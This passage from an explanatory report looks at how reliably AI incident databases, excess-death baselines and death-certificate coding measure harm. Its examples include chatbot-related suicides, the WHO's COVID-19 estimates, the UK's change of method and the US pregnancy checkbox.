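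A change in the mix of products can also distort the comparison, because an error that is constant for each product may not cancel in the total. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this makes any error in generalising from ChatGPT more important. If 0.15% is right for ChatGPT but the share on other chatbots is 0.45%, the average across all users would rise from 0.21% to 0.27%, and exposure would have grown by a factor of 3.9, not 3.

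### When publicity brings in reports

The chance of being recorded is probably the least stable of the three factors. People who monitor drug and vaccine safety use the term "stimulated reporting" for a rise in reports after publicity about a suspected side effect.

In 2017 New Zealand's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients taking the antidepressant venlafaxine to a different generic version. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, compared media coverage with reports to the national centre for suspected adverse reactions. The centre received an average of 6 reports a month about the new version before any coverage, 25.5 while newspapers were covering patients' complaints in early 2018, and 79 during four months of television coverage later that year. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television bulletins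 had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. Reporting then returned to roughly its earlier level.

The switch had taken place months before the coverage, so a change in exposure probably doesn't explain the rise. The extra reports may have included new symptoms, not just old ones that people had previously kept to themselves. MacKrill and colleagues interpret the rise as a nocebo response, in which people who expect side effects experience more symptoms or blame ordinary ones on the medicine. A count of reports can't separate new symptoms from greater willingness to report. The count can also add to the publicity, as it did when viewers of one of the bulletins heard that more than 200 people had already reported reactions.

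Something similar could happen with chatbots. After a widely covered lawsuit, more bereaved parents may look through their child's chat history, and more journalists may ask about it. AI databases would then include deaths they would previously have missed. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, attributes part of the database's growth to closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

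One possible correction is to divide the number of AI incidents by the amount of all AI news. The OECD (2026) found that the number of incidents in AIM was rising but their share of AI-related events was stable. By December 2026, the OECD stated on the monitor's page that the share had fallen. The share is useful for checking claims that harm is taking over the news, but it doesn't measure harm per use. A month with many product launches would lower the share even if AI did as much damage as before.

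### Two lists from the same newspapers

Epidemiologists have a method for estimating how many cases their records miss. Capture-recapture, which ecologists also use to count animals, relies on the overlap between two incomplete lists. If list A has $n_A$ cases, list B has $n_B$, and $m$ cases appear on both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m}$$

If list B contains a third of the cases on list A, it probably contains about a third of all cases. This inference works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other.

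Two lists of news stories break that condition. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms and newspapers cover 300 of them. One database picks up half of the covered harms, which is 150, and another independently picks up 40%, which is 120. They should have about 60 in common, and the estimate is

$$\frac{150 \times 120}{60} = 300$$

The method estimates only the number of harms in the news and leaves out the other 700. If the two databases had sampled independently from all 1,000 harms, the expected overlap would have been 18, which would give an estimate of 1,000.

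The main AI incident lists share this raw material. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIM and a third repository, AIAAIC, and could represent every entry by a media article. *Whose Risks Count?* adds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations. A failure by a famous company is likely to be on every list, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further.

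Poor matching causes the opposite error. If a researcher misses that two differently titled records describe the same event, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. False cases need separate treatment, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts the method to error-prone diagnoses. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using capture-recapture on incomplete logs of AI agents and tests the method on synthetic data.

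Published totals are rarely enough for the calculation. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* used 1,143 child-related incidents from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID, after removing the duplicates needed to estimate the number of missing cases. A news-based list would be better paired with a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as coroners' files. Lawsuits are less suitable because they often generate the news coverage.

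### The path of one figure

The AIID's annual total shows how people can attach a cause to a count as they repeat it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), gave 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Stanford HAI warned that the AIID favours English-language media and highly visible incidents, and noted in a footnote that the totals for past years keep changing. But it also presented AIM, which peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, as showing the same sharp increase, without mentioning that the two databases probably share many sources.

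The trade press then offered explanations. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* repeated all three numbers and attributed the increase to "a broader presence of these systems". CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) went further and said the curve "is not an artefact of expanded media attention" but reflects the scale of deployment. Four months earlier, Atherton had told Booth that media attention was part of the reason. The annual totals can't settle this because they don't measure AI use or media attention.

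Greater use could still plausibly explain part of the rise. If the tripling of US chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm is a fair guide to chatbot use, AIID incidents per user fell by about half in 2025. But chatbot use is a poor denominator for the whole database. Booth reports that since 2023, deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. The total also combines opposite trends, since reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025 while reports of malicious use grew.

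The 55% increase could turn out to be larger, because when Stanford HAI took its figures, late reports had had less time to reach the AIID for 2025 than for 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republished an earlier version of the series, taken from the AI Index, with a similar warning about revisions. The rising curve on all four sites comes from one database.

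The database also influences newspapers. The AI Incident Database's (2026) roundup for early 2026 says that a Guardian article had taken up the database's earlier analysis of deepfake fraud. It adds that such scams are prominent in news reporting and therefore in the material the database receives. A newspaper can report a trend that press coverage helped to create, and its article can prompt more submissions to the database.

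## How much does an estimate of excess deaths depend on the baseline?

Unlike a count of incidents, an estimate of excess deaths doesn't depend on somebody noticing AI's part in each case, because it starts from all deaths, whatever their cause. Many countries register nearly every death, so the total is often reliable. But nobody can observe the baseline, so statisticians have to forecast it from earlier years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, expert teams' forecasts for the same countries sometimes differed by more than 100,000 deaths.

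### Four ways to forecast the same year

Suppose a town records 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108 deaths in five successive years, then 112 in the sixth, when a new disease arrives. The simplest baseline is the average of the earlier years:

$$E = \frac{100+102+104+106+108}{5} = 104$$

The average gives an excess of 8, but it doesn't account for deaths already rising by 2 a year. A linear trend, $E_t = a + bt$, fitted to the five years gives 110 expected deaths in the sixth, so the excess is only 2.

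A spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces joined end to end, so it can follow bends that a straight line would miss. The town's deaths lie exactly on a line, so a spline also gives 110. The two methods give different estimates if the fifth year is mild, with 104 deaths instead of 108. A standard cubic spline through all five points is then falling where the data end, and it continues down to about 101.

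| Baseline | Excess if the fifth year had 108 deaths | Excess if it had 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 8.8 |
| Linear trend | 2 | 5.2 |
| Spline through every point | 2 | 11.1 |

Statisticians usually make their splines stiffer than this one, but the last year or two can still have a large influence on the forecast.

A regression on population and age forecasts death rates and multiplies them by the number of people. In a simple version, the expected deaths in age group $a$ and year $t$ are given by

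$$\log E_{a,t} = \log N_{a,t} + \alpha_a + \beta_a t$$

where $N_{a,t}$ is the number of people in the group, $\alpha_a$ sets its level of mortality and $\beta_a$ its trend. Suppose everyone who died in the town was elderly, and that 10% of its elderly residents die each year. There were 1,000 of them in the first year and 1,080 in the fifth. If a new retirement home brings the number to 1,120 in the sixth year, the regression expects 112 deaths and the excess is zero.

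### Germany's 195,000 deaths

In May 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) published estimates of excess deaths for every country in 2020 and 2021. *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. For countries with monthly data, it usually fitted one spline to the yearly trend from 2015 to 2019 and another to the seasons. The WHO estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany. The estimate in the World Mortality Dataset, a public collection of national death counts, was 85,123 for the same two years, according to *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations* (Ferenci, 2023).

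Part of the error came from the data. WHO had scaled up Germany's deaths for 2016 to 2018 to allow for incomplete registration, although German registration is excellent. This made 2019 look like a dip, and the spline extended the dip into the pandemic years, so the expected deaths were too low. Wakefield, one of the statisticians, told the University of Washington that the team realised there was a problem "almost straight away". They returned to the unadjusted counts, replaced the yearly spline with a straight line and got 122,000 excess deaths. The team's later paper, *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022), reports that the same changes raised Sweden's excess from 11,300 to 13,400. Germany's figure has since changed again. *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration* found 101,505 in a WHO dataset, but not in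 any of the WHO-endorsed papers it cites.

It's not settled how much of the problem the spline caused. The WHO team (Knutson and colleagues) found that a spline and a line gave similar results for Germany once they used unadjusted counts. Ferenci also used unadjusted counts, but the spline still turned downwards because Germany really did have fewer deaths in 2019. Ferenci's spline treated time as continuous, while the WHO team's used whole calendar years for the trend.

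Ferenci then simulated death counts resembling Germany's, so the right answer was known, and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings. WHO's original settings did very badly, but less flexible splines did much better. A linear trend could do very well if it started in a suitable year. No method was best in every case, but the average was almost always the worst.

### Three global totals

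Msemburi and colleagues estimated 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, with a 95% interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022), from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), had put the figure at 18.2 million, with an interval of 17.1 to 19.6 million. During the pandemic, *Nature* reported a range of 12 to 22 million from *The Economist*.

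The WHO and IHME intervals don't overlap, although both are supposed to contain the same number with 95% probability. Each interval allows for uncertainty within one team's model, but not for the possibility that the other team's model was better.

The baseline explains only part of this gap. WHO had no death counts for 84 of 194 countries in the pandemic years, so it had to estimate actual deaths there as well as expected deaths. Knutson and colleagues criticise IHME for modelling the logarithm of the excess rate, which rules out a negative excess in any country without data. They also think IHME's intervals are too narrow, and they criticise *The Economist* for leaving the uncertainty in expected deaths out of its intervals. IHME and *The Economist* are their competitors, but the criticisms are specific enough for others to check.

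Japan is a cleaner test of the baseline because its death counts are complete. For 2020 and 2021, IHME estimated 111,000 excess deaths there and *The Economist* estimated 12,000, while the World Mortality Dataset showed a deficit of 13,100. Schöley, Karlinsky and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Conflicting COVID-19 excess mortality estimates* that IHME must have expected 2,725,833 deaths, since Japan recorded 2,836,833. That is 0.9% fewer than in 2018 and 2019, although Japan's annual deaths had risen without interruption for 20 years. The World Mortality Dataset's deficit implies a baseline of about 2,849,900 deaths. This is less than 5% higher than IHME's baseline, but it changes the estimate from an excess of 111,000 deaths to a deficit of 13,100.

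WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) extends the earlier estimates, giving 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Its figure for 2021 is 10.4 million, almost the same as before. The broad conclusion that the official toll was far too low is therefore unchanged, although some national figures have not held up.

### The UK changes its method

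ONS, the UK's Office for National Statistics, used to take the average number of deaths in five recent years as its baseline. In February 2024 it switched to a regression on age, sex, population, season and trend. Its working group had considered several alternatives, including neural networks, according to ONS's *Excess deaths* (2024). ONS also recalculated earlier years:

| Year | Excess, old method | Excess, new method | 95% interval, new method |
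|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 36,836 | 30,858 | 27,471 to 34,244 |
| 2018 | 25,224 | 522 | −1,771 to 2,814 |
| 2019 | 6,006 | −34,408 | −38,973 to −29,843 |
| 2020 | 84,064 | 76,412 | 72,453 to 80,371 |
| 2022 | 38,960 | 43,456 | 32,124 to 54,789 |
| 2023 | 31,442 | 10,994 | 8,719 to 13,269 |

Changing the baseline removed about two-thirds of the excess for 2023, although the deaths had been counted correctly. The old average did not account for a growing and ageing population. People aged 70 or over made up 11.5% of the UK population in 2006 and 13.8% in 2023, so more deaths should be expected. How ONS handled pandemic months in the baseline also accounted for a large part of the change for 2023. The excess for 2020, which was large, fell by only 9%.

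The result for 2019 is a reason to be cautious about the intervals. The UK had 34,408 fewer deaths than the new method expected, and the interval is far from zero, yet no event explains the shortfall. The shortfall may well be real, since the age-standardised death rate fell by 3.9% that year. But if deaths in an ordinary year can differ from the baseline by that much, an excess of 10,994 in 2023 needn't have a special cause either. ONS calculates its intervals from the uncertainty in expected deaths alone and treats the observed number as exact, so the intervals don't show how far deaths in an ordinary year might differ from the baseline.

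ONS labels the new estimates "official statistics in development". In November 2024 the UK Statistics Authority's *Options for refining the excess mortality methodology* (2024) reopened the question of whether to project the trend forwards or carry forward the level at the end of the baseline period. For the invented town, projecting gives an excess of 2 and carrying forward gives 4.

### Many baselines for the same deaths

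In *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022) calculated excess mortality for 2020 in 26 countries under 16 combinations of baseline choices. They used death rates with and without adjustment for age, four forecasting methods, three sets of past years, and weekly or monthly data. Choosing weekly or monthly data made little difference. But when they added a trend to an average of age-adjusted rates, Lithuania's excess became nearly four times as large, moving it from eleventh place to first.

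*Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021* (Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis, 2023) estimates excess deaths in 33 countries using every possible baseline period. The size of the excess varied widely, but the countries' rankings hardly changed. This is compatible with Lithuania's jump, which came from adding a trend, not from changing the baseline years.

Whether the choice of baseline matters also depends on the size of the effect. *Excess mortality due to Covid-19* compared 2020 with the four years before it. Germany had 2.4% fewer deaths than expected when the baseline was average death rates, but 0.9% more when it included a trend. Spain had 14.8% more deaths than expected from average rates, and adding a trend made almost no difference.

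A little algebra helps to explain the contrast. Epidemiologists call the excess divided by the expected deaths the P-score. If the baseline is wrong by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, the excess is wrong by

$$\frac{\varepsilon E}{Y - E} = \frac{\varepsilon}{P}$$

as a fraction of itself, where $Y$ is the observed number of deaths. Msemburi and colleagues estimated a P-score of 97% for Peru, so a 1% error in the baseline changes Peru's excess by about 1%. With a P-score of 2%, the same error changes the excess by half.

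New Zealand's P-score is about 2%. Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, used one model to estimate excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, with baselines that began in different years but all ended in 2019. The model estimated a deficit of 316 deaths with a baseline starting in 2016, an excess of 2,118 with one starting in 2015, and an excess of 4,073 with one starting in 2011. Their preferred baseline, which started in 2014, gave an excess of 2,849.

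The original article had put that preferred figure at 1,040, using the same death data and computer code. The national statistics office then revised its population estimates after a census. The new estimate for June 2023 was only 0.9% lower, but the reduction was concentrated in the older age groups, where most deaths occur. With fewer old people in the population estimates, the model predicted fewer deaths, so the estimated excess nearly tripled.

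### Hurricane Maria and the people who left

Population estimates mattered even more in Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria struck on 20 September 2017. The official death toll stood at 64 for months because it included only deaths that officials had individually linked to the storm. That approach relies on death certificates, which often omit a storm's role in a death.

*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households and found 38 deaths between the storm and the end of the year, equivalent to an annual rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people. Compared with the official rate for the same months of 2016, this implied 4,645 excess deaths across the island. The 95% interval was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the estimate scales up 38 deaths. The survey also couldn't reach households whose only member had died.

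The government commissioned a further study from George Washington University, published as *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico* (2018). Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues compared registered deaths from September 2017 to February 2018 with a baseline from a regression fitted to deaths since 2010. Their estimate depended on how many people they assumed were still on the island. If the population had followed its pre-storm trend, the excess was 1,191 deaths (interval 836 to 1,544). When they allowed for the residents who had left, around 8% of the population by February, the excess was 2,975 (interval 2,658 to 3,290).

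The higher figure is more credible because so many people had left. The government adopted it as the official toll. It still depends on an assumption about who left, since the departure of a frail 85-year-old lowers expected deaths far more than a student's. Even the lower figure is more than 18 times the original count of 64, so the excess was good evidence that the original count was far too low, but much weaker evidence of the exact number of deaths.

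### How to keep the choice honest

When an effect is small, a team that chooses its baseline after seeing the results can get almost any answer it wants. In New Zealand, a critic of the government could cite 4,073 excess deaths and a supporter could cite a deficit, each with a respectable method. Fixing the baseline in advance prevents this. ONS, for example, has a written rule to fit its model to five years of data that end a year before the month in question, leaving out months in which COVID-19 caused at least 15% of UK deaths. Another threshold might be just as reasonable, but using the same rule every month gives ONS less room to adjust an unwelcome figure.

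Reporting several baselines shows readers how much the estimate depends on the choice. Plank and colleagues published results for all seven of theirs. Six gave a positive excess, but only four of the intervals excluded zero, so the evidence for an excess is moderate. Agreement between baselines can also mislead if they share an input. All seven used the same population estimates, so another census could shift all the results.

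Researchers can also test a method by using it to forecast earlier years, before the suspected cause existed. In the invented town, the average of the first four years was 103 deaths, 5 fewer than occurred in the fifth. The average of the first three was 4 fewer than occurred in the fourth. A linear trend would have predicted both years correctly. These tests give a reason to prefer the trend before anyone sees the 112 deaths of the sixth year. With real data, the size of the forecast errors is also a better guide to uncertainty than the interval from a single model.

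A model that predicted past years well may still forecast badly if conditions change. Some errors are easier to spot by eye, so Ferenci recommends plotting the data, the fitted curve and the forecast before trusting any result. A plot of Germany's expected deaths would have shown them turning downwards for no good reason.

### AI has no clean start date

The hurricane arrived on a known day, and the pandemic reached most countries within a few months, but people took up chatbots gradually over several years. If chatbots were already causing deaths in those years, a baseline drawn from those years includes the deaths.

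Suppose a country would have 1,000 suicides every year without chatbots. Chatbots cause none in the first two years, then 10, 20, 30 and 40 in the next four. A statistician who uses the first five years as a baseline has counts of 1,000, 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030. Their average is 1,012, so the excess in the sixth year, which has 1,040 suicides, appears to be 28. A linear trend predicts 1,036, so the excess appears to be 4, a tenth of the true effect. The linear trend worked better for a sudden disease, but it works worse here because it treats the growing harm as part of the normal trend.

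Pandemic researchers had a milder version of this problem. *A contribution to discern the true impact of covid-19 on human mortality* (2024) warns that including 2020 and 2021 in later baselines inflates them and makes the pandemic's effect harder to see. ONS could remove the worst months from its baseline because death certificates listed COVID-19, but nobody has a comparable record for identifying the months with the most chatbot-related deaths. OHID, the health improvement office for England, distinguishes fixed baselines, which measure the effect of one event, from rolling baselines, which are for continuous monitoring. A rolling baseline for AI would soon show only whether the current year was worse than other years with widespread AI use.

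A fixed baseline would have to end before chatbots were common. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the pandemic distorted the years just before that. This leaves something like 2015 to 2019, which a statistician would have to project seven years forwards to reach 2026. If yearly deaths scatter around a straight line with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of a forecast for year $x$ from $n$ earlier years $x_i$ is

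$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the middle of the baseline period. With five years of data, this is about 1.4σ for the next year and 3.0σ for the seventh. At 1,000 suicides a year, chance alone gives a σ of about 32, so the standard error grows from about 46 deaths to 96. The true effect in the example was 40. And the formula assumes that the old trend would have continued unchanged, which becomes less plausible with every year.

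Studying a larger population would reduce the role of chance but not errors in the baseline. In New Zealand, the choice of starting year changed the estimated excess by about 3% of expected deaths. If estimates of excess suicides were equally sensitive, that choice could raise or lower the estimate by 1,500 in a country with 50,000 suicides a year, while the standard deviation from chance would be only about 224. An additional 500 suicides caused by AI would be a serious public health problem but could be undetectable in the national total.

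The opposite mistake is just as easy when a harm was already rising before AI became common. If losses from fraud had followed the same path as deaths in the invented town, someone using the average of past years as a baseline would attribute a rise of 8 to AI when at most 2 was new. Even a perfect baseline wouldn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed in the same period. Msemburi and colleagues give the example of Armenia, where an armed conflict accounted for part of the excess deaths in 2020.

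Excess methods should therefore work best for AI harms that are large or begin abruptly, such as a jump in a rare type of fraud when a new tool comes out. For gradual harms, researchers can avoid a long forecast by comparing people who use AI with similar people who don't, in the same year. This is easier for automated driving, because the baseline can be crashes by human drivers on the same roads at the same time.

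## How reliable are the causes written on death certificates?

The cause on a death certificate is somebody's judgement, often made with little information, and official statistics keep only part of it. Anyone who wanted an official count of deaths involving AI would probably still start with certificates, because each one gives a cause for a named person's death. An estimate of excess deaths is a total and can't identify the people who would have lived.

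### From the doctor to the statistic

A doctor usually fills in the certificate, or a coroner or medical examiner if the death was violent or unexplained. Part 1 of the standard form is for the causal sequence, starting with the immediate cause of death and working backwards. Part 2 is for other conditions that contributed. An elderly woman's certificate might give these causes:

- **Part 1:** a blood clot in the lung, due to a broken hip, due to a fall at home
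- **Part 2:** osteoporosis

Software and trained coders then translate the doctor's words into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the WHO maintains, and select one underlying cause. This is the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced a fatal injury. In this example, it is the fall. If the doctor has written an implausible sequence, the ICD's rules can lead them to choose a different cause.

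Most published tables count only underlying causes, so they count this death as a fall and leave out the osteoporosis. Counting each death once makes the causes add up to the total number of deaths. But-for causes don't add up this way, because one death can have several. Either stronger bones or a handrail might have saved the woman. For suicides, the codes mainly record intent and method, so they usually leave out the events that led up to the death, even if the coroner knew about them.

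Death certificates can omit what led to the death. In *Place and cause of death among people with chronic neurological diseases*, a study of deaths in Munich, a substantial proportion of certificates named only a final mechanism such as cardiorespiratory failure, which happens in nearly every death. Physicians often could not work out how the patient's disease had led to it.

### How often certificates are wrong

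Researchers can check death certificates against autopsies. *Assessing quality of medical death certification*, which covers hospitals in Mexico, cites a 2003 meta-analysis of 53 autopsy series that found a median diagnostic error rate of 23.5%, ranging from 4.1% to 49.8%. Doctors may be more likely to request an autopsy when a death puzzles them, so the error rate for ordinary deaths could be lower. But a doctor who makes the right diagnosis can still fill in the certificate badly.

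The error rate also depends heavily on the disease. *Accuracy of Death Certificates and Assessment of Factors for Misclassification* compared certificates with pathologists' conclusions for 450 consecutive autopsies at a Japanese geriatric hospital. The two agreed on the underlying cause in 48% of cases overall, but in 81% for cancer, 55% for heart disease and only 9% for pneumonia. Pneumonia is often the last complication of another illness, so doctors may have recorded it instead of the illness that led to it.

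Totals can look much more accurate than the individual records behind them. *Misclassification of causes of death among a small all-autopsied group* compared the death certificates and autopsy reports of 268 former nuclear workers, checking only whether both put the underlying cause in the same broad ICD chapter, such as all cancers or all respiratory diseases. They did in 74.6% of cases. The table shows four chapters, with the autopsy totals calculated from the study's error counts.

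| Underlying cause | Deaths on certificates | Deaths in autopsy reports | Same person on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory disease | 108 | 121 | 90 |
| Cancer | 80 | 83 | 72 |
| Respiratory disease | 26 | 19 | 10 |
| External causes | 15 | 13 | 12 |

Death certificates wrongly listed cancer in eight cases and missed it in 11, so the total was too low by only three. This is reassuring for someone who needs national totals, but a study of the individual deaths would still misclassify 19 of them.

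Expert reviewers can also be unsure what caused a death. In *Causes of death in Tonga*, a medical reviewer compared the death certificates of 294 people with their hospital records and found major discrepancies in 32% of cases. But the reviewer was highly certain of the underlying cause in only 73 cases, and 24% of those had major discrepancies. Reviewers would be even less certain about AI's role in a death, because an autopsy can reveal a tumour but can't show that a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

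### Dying with COVID-19 or from it

In the first months of the pandemic, Public Health England (PHE) published a daily count of everyone in England who had died after testing positive for COVID-19, regardless of the cause of death or the time since the test. Someone who recovered in April and died in a car crash in July would have been counted. *Behind the headlines* (2020), a post on the blog of PHE's successor, UKHSA, explains that PHE chose this rule in April to avoid underestimating the death toll.

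The rule worked fairly well at first, when most people who died after a positive test had been tested recently. By summer there were few new infections, but a growing number of survivors, many of them old and ill, were dying of other causes. In August 2020 PHE switched its headline figure to deaths within 28 days of a first positive test. Heneghan and Oke (2020), in *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths*, calculated that England's total fell from 42,072 to 36,695, a drop of 13%, while July's figure fell from 2,086 to 574. The error was therefore modest over the whole epidemic but made up much of the latest month's count, which people were using to judge whether the epidemic was ending.

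The new rule made errors in the other direction. PHE had reviewed 4,219 deaths that a 28-day limit would exclude, and 54% had COVID-19 on the certificate. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to updated PHE measures to record COVID-19 deaths*, Sheila Bird, a statistician who reviewed the change for PHE, reported that the certificate mentioned COVID-19 in 73% of deaths 29 to 42 days after the test, 48% of deaths after 43 to 60 days, and around 30% of later ones. The share falls gradually, so any single cut-off will include some deaths from other causes and exclude some from COVID-19. Bird wanted PHE to publish early, middle and late deaths separately.

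Neither rule could count people who had never been tested. Paul Hunter, another of the experts, pointed out that death certificates mentioned COVID-19 in 51,210 deaths in England and Wales by the end of July, while the new daily figures showed 41,189 for the whole UK. Even the certificates probably missed cases, since excess deaths in March and April were higher still. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, said there was "no truly 'correct' count" but thought the certificates were the best available.

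A count of people who died within 28 days of using a chatbot would have the same kind of error as PHE's figures, but a much larger one. COVID-19 infections were fairly rare and often dangerous, whereas hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. As more people started using them, the count would approach the total number of deaths, even if chatbots were harmless.

### Overdoses with no drug, suicides with no intent

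Death certificates can also omit a cause. Many US certificates for fatal overdoses don't name the drug, so any opioid deaths among them are missing from the opioid figures. *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* describes two attempts to correct for this. Buchanich and colleagues assumed that opioids were involved in the same share of accidental overdoses whether or not the certificate named a drug, and concluded that official figures might have missed about 70,000 opioid deaths between 1999 and 2015. Ruhm used a statistical model for 2015 and estimated 12.46 opioid deaths per 100,000 people, 21% more than the reported 10.31.

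Suppose a state has 1,000 overdose deaths, and coroners name a drug on 800 of the death certificates and an opioid on 480 of those. Buchanich and colleagues' method would attribute the same share, 60%, of the other 200 deaths to opioids, giving a total of 600. If coroners then start naming the drug every time, the recorded number of opioid deaths will rise from 480 to 600 with no increase in actual deaths. The correction can fail if the deaths with no drug named differ from the rest, for example because rural coroners run fewer tests and rural people take different drugs.

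Even when a certificate names the drug, coding can lose that detail. *What Your Death Certificate Says About You May Be Wrong* (Peppin, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) criticises the ICD for putting many different opioids under a few codes. Fentanyl from a pharmacy and fentanyl from an illegal laboratory both fall under "other synthetic narcotics", though they call for different policies. A code for "AI" that covered chatbots, cloned voices and self-driving cars would have the same weakness.

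For suicide, the missing information is usually intent. Before 1968, the ICD required certifiers to classify a violent death as suicide, accident or assault. *Suicide or undetermined intent?* reports that when the ICD added a category for undetermined intent, recorded suicides fell by 5–6% in the United States and Finland as deaths moved into it. Slovakia is an extreme modern case. Its rate of undetermined deaths in 2020 was 2.78 times its suicide rate, compared with a proposed European benchmark of 0.2, according to *Suicide rates in the Slovak Republic in 2011–2020*. If a third of those deaths were suicides, Slovakia's true suicide rate would be nearly double the official one. But half of the undetermined deaths were among people aged 70 or over, so many may have been accidents.

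Drug deaths are especially hard to classify. *Autopsy rates and the misclassification of suicide and accident deaths* points out that investigators rely heavily on suicide notes to establish intent, and that there is often no note. In the United States, the rate of fatal drug poisoning rose by 125% between 2000 and 2013. Certifiers recorded most of these deaths as accidental or undetermined, but *Variable Classification of Drug-Intoxication Suicides across US States* argues that many were probably suicides.

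Chat logs could make this problem worse for anyone studying AI. If a coroner finds plans for suicide in a dead man's chatbot conversations, a death that would have been recorded as an accidental overdose is recorded as a suicide. This would make the records more accurate, but only for people who confided in a chatbot. Their recorded suicide rate would rise relative to everyone else's, even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

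### The US pregnancy checkbox

Maternal mortality is the best-documented cautionary example for anyone who wants to list AI as a cause on death certificates. The WHO defines a maternal death as one during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy produced or made worse, excluding accidental and incidental causes. Certificates often miss these deaths because the doctor may write "heart failure" without mentioning a recent birth. *Incompleteness and misclassification of maternal death recording* pooled four studies and estimated that records correctly identified 61% of maternal deaths, with a wide interval of 37% to 82%.

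US states began adding a question to death certificates in 2003 about whether a woman had been pregnant when she died or in the previous year, and the last state did so in 2017. The question concerned only timing, but the coding system used the answer to decide the cause of death. Our World in Data's *The rise in reported maternal mortality rates in the US* (2024) explains that the system counted a death as maternal if the woman was aged 10 to 54, had died of a medical condition, and had a box ticked for current or very recent pregnancy, whatever else the certificate said. A pregnant woman who died of an unrelated cancer could therefore count as a maternal death.

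Certifiers could also tick the pregnancy box by mistake. In 2013, certificates recorded 147 women aged 85 or over as pregnant at death or within the previous year, according to *Good News* (2024), a press release from the publisher Elsevier. The director of Louisiana's review committee for maternal deaths told Michigan Public (2024) that her committee often finds the box ticked on the certificate of a 70-year-old man. *Causes contributing to the excess maternal mortality risk for women* cites studies that put overreporting from such errors at 21% in four states and 50% in Texas.

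Because states added the pregnancy checkbox to their death certificates in different years, the national maternal mortality rate climbed gradually and looked like a worsening crisis. In *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020) used this staggered timing to measure the checkbox's effect. They compared each state's rate just before and just after it changed its form, and found that the checkbox added an average of 9.6 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births (95% interval 8.6 to 10.6). They then modelled the national rate as if every state had used the checkbox from 1999, and as if no state ever had. Neither scenario produced a significant trend up to 2017.

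This doesn't mean that all the added deaths were false, since the box also caught real cases. Rossen and colleagues cite a four-state study in which certificates identified 62% of true cases, and researchers could confirm a pregnancy in 68% of recorded ones. If 1,000 certificates record a maternal death under those conditions, 680 are confirmed, and these are 62% of the true total:

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.68}{0.62} \approx 1097$$

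The official total would then be slightly too low, even though nearly a third of the cases in it were doubtful.

### Critics and defenders of the official rate

CDC stopped using the checkbox for women aged 45 or older in 2018, but the dispute continued. Joseph, Lisonkova and colleagues (2024) recounted maternal deaths for 1999–2002 and 2018–2021, including only those where the certificate mentioned pregnancy among the causes. According to ProPublica, the rate rose from 9.7 to 23.6 per 100,000 births under the official method, but only from 10.2 to 10.4 in the recount. Joseph and colleagues also found a 46-fold increase in recorded maternal deaths among women with cancer, which probably reflects coding more than any change in the danger of pregnancy.

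CDC replied that the new method had "produced a substantial undercount", according to *CDC responds to maternal death rate study, refutes claims* in Becker's Hospital Review. If a pregnant woman dies from high blood pressure and the doctor writes only "hypertension", her death is counted using the pregnancy checkbox but not using Joseph's method. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the study incomplete and said that it distracted from preventing deaths. The study may have been a distraction, but that isn't evidence about whether the rate rose.

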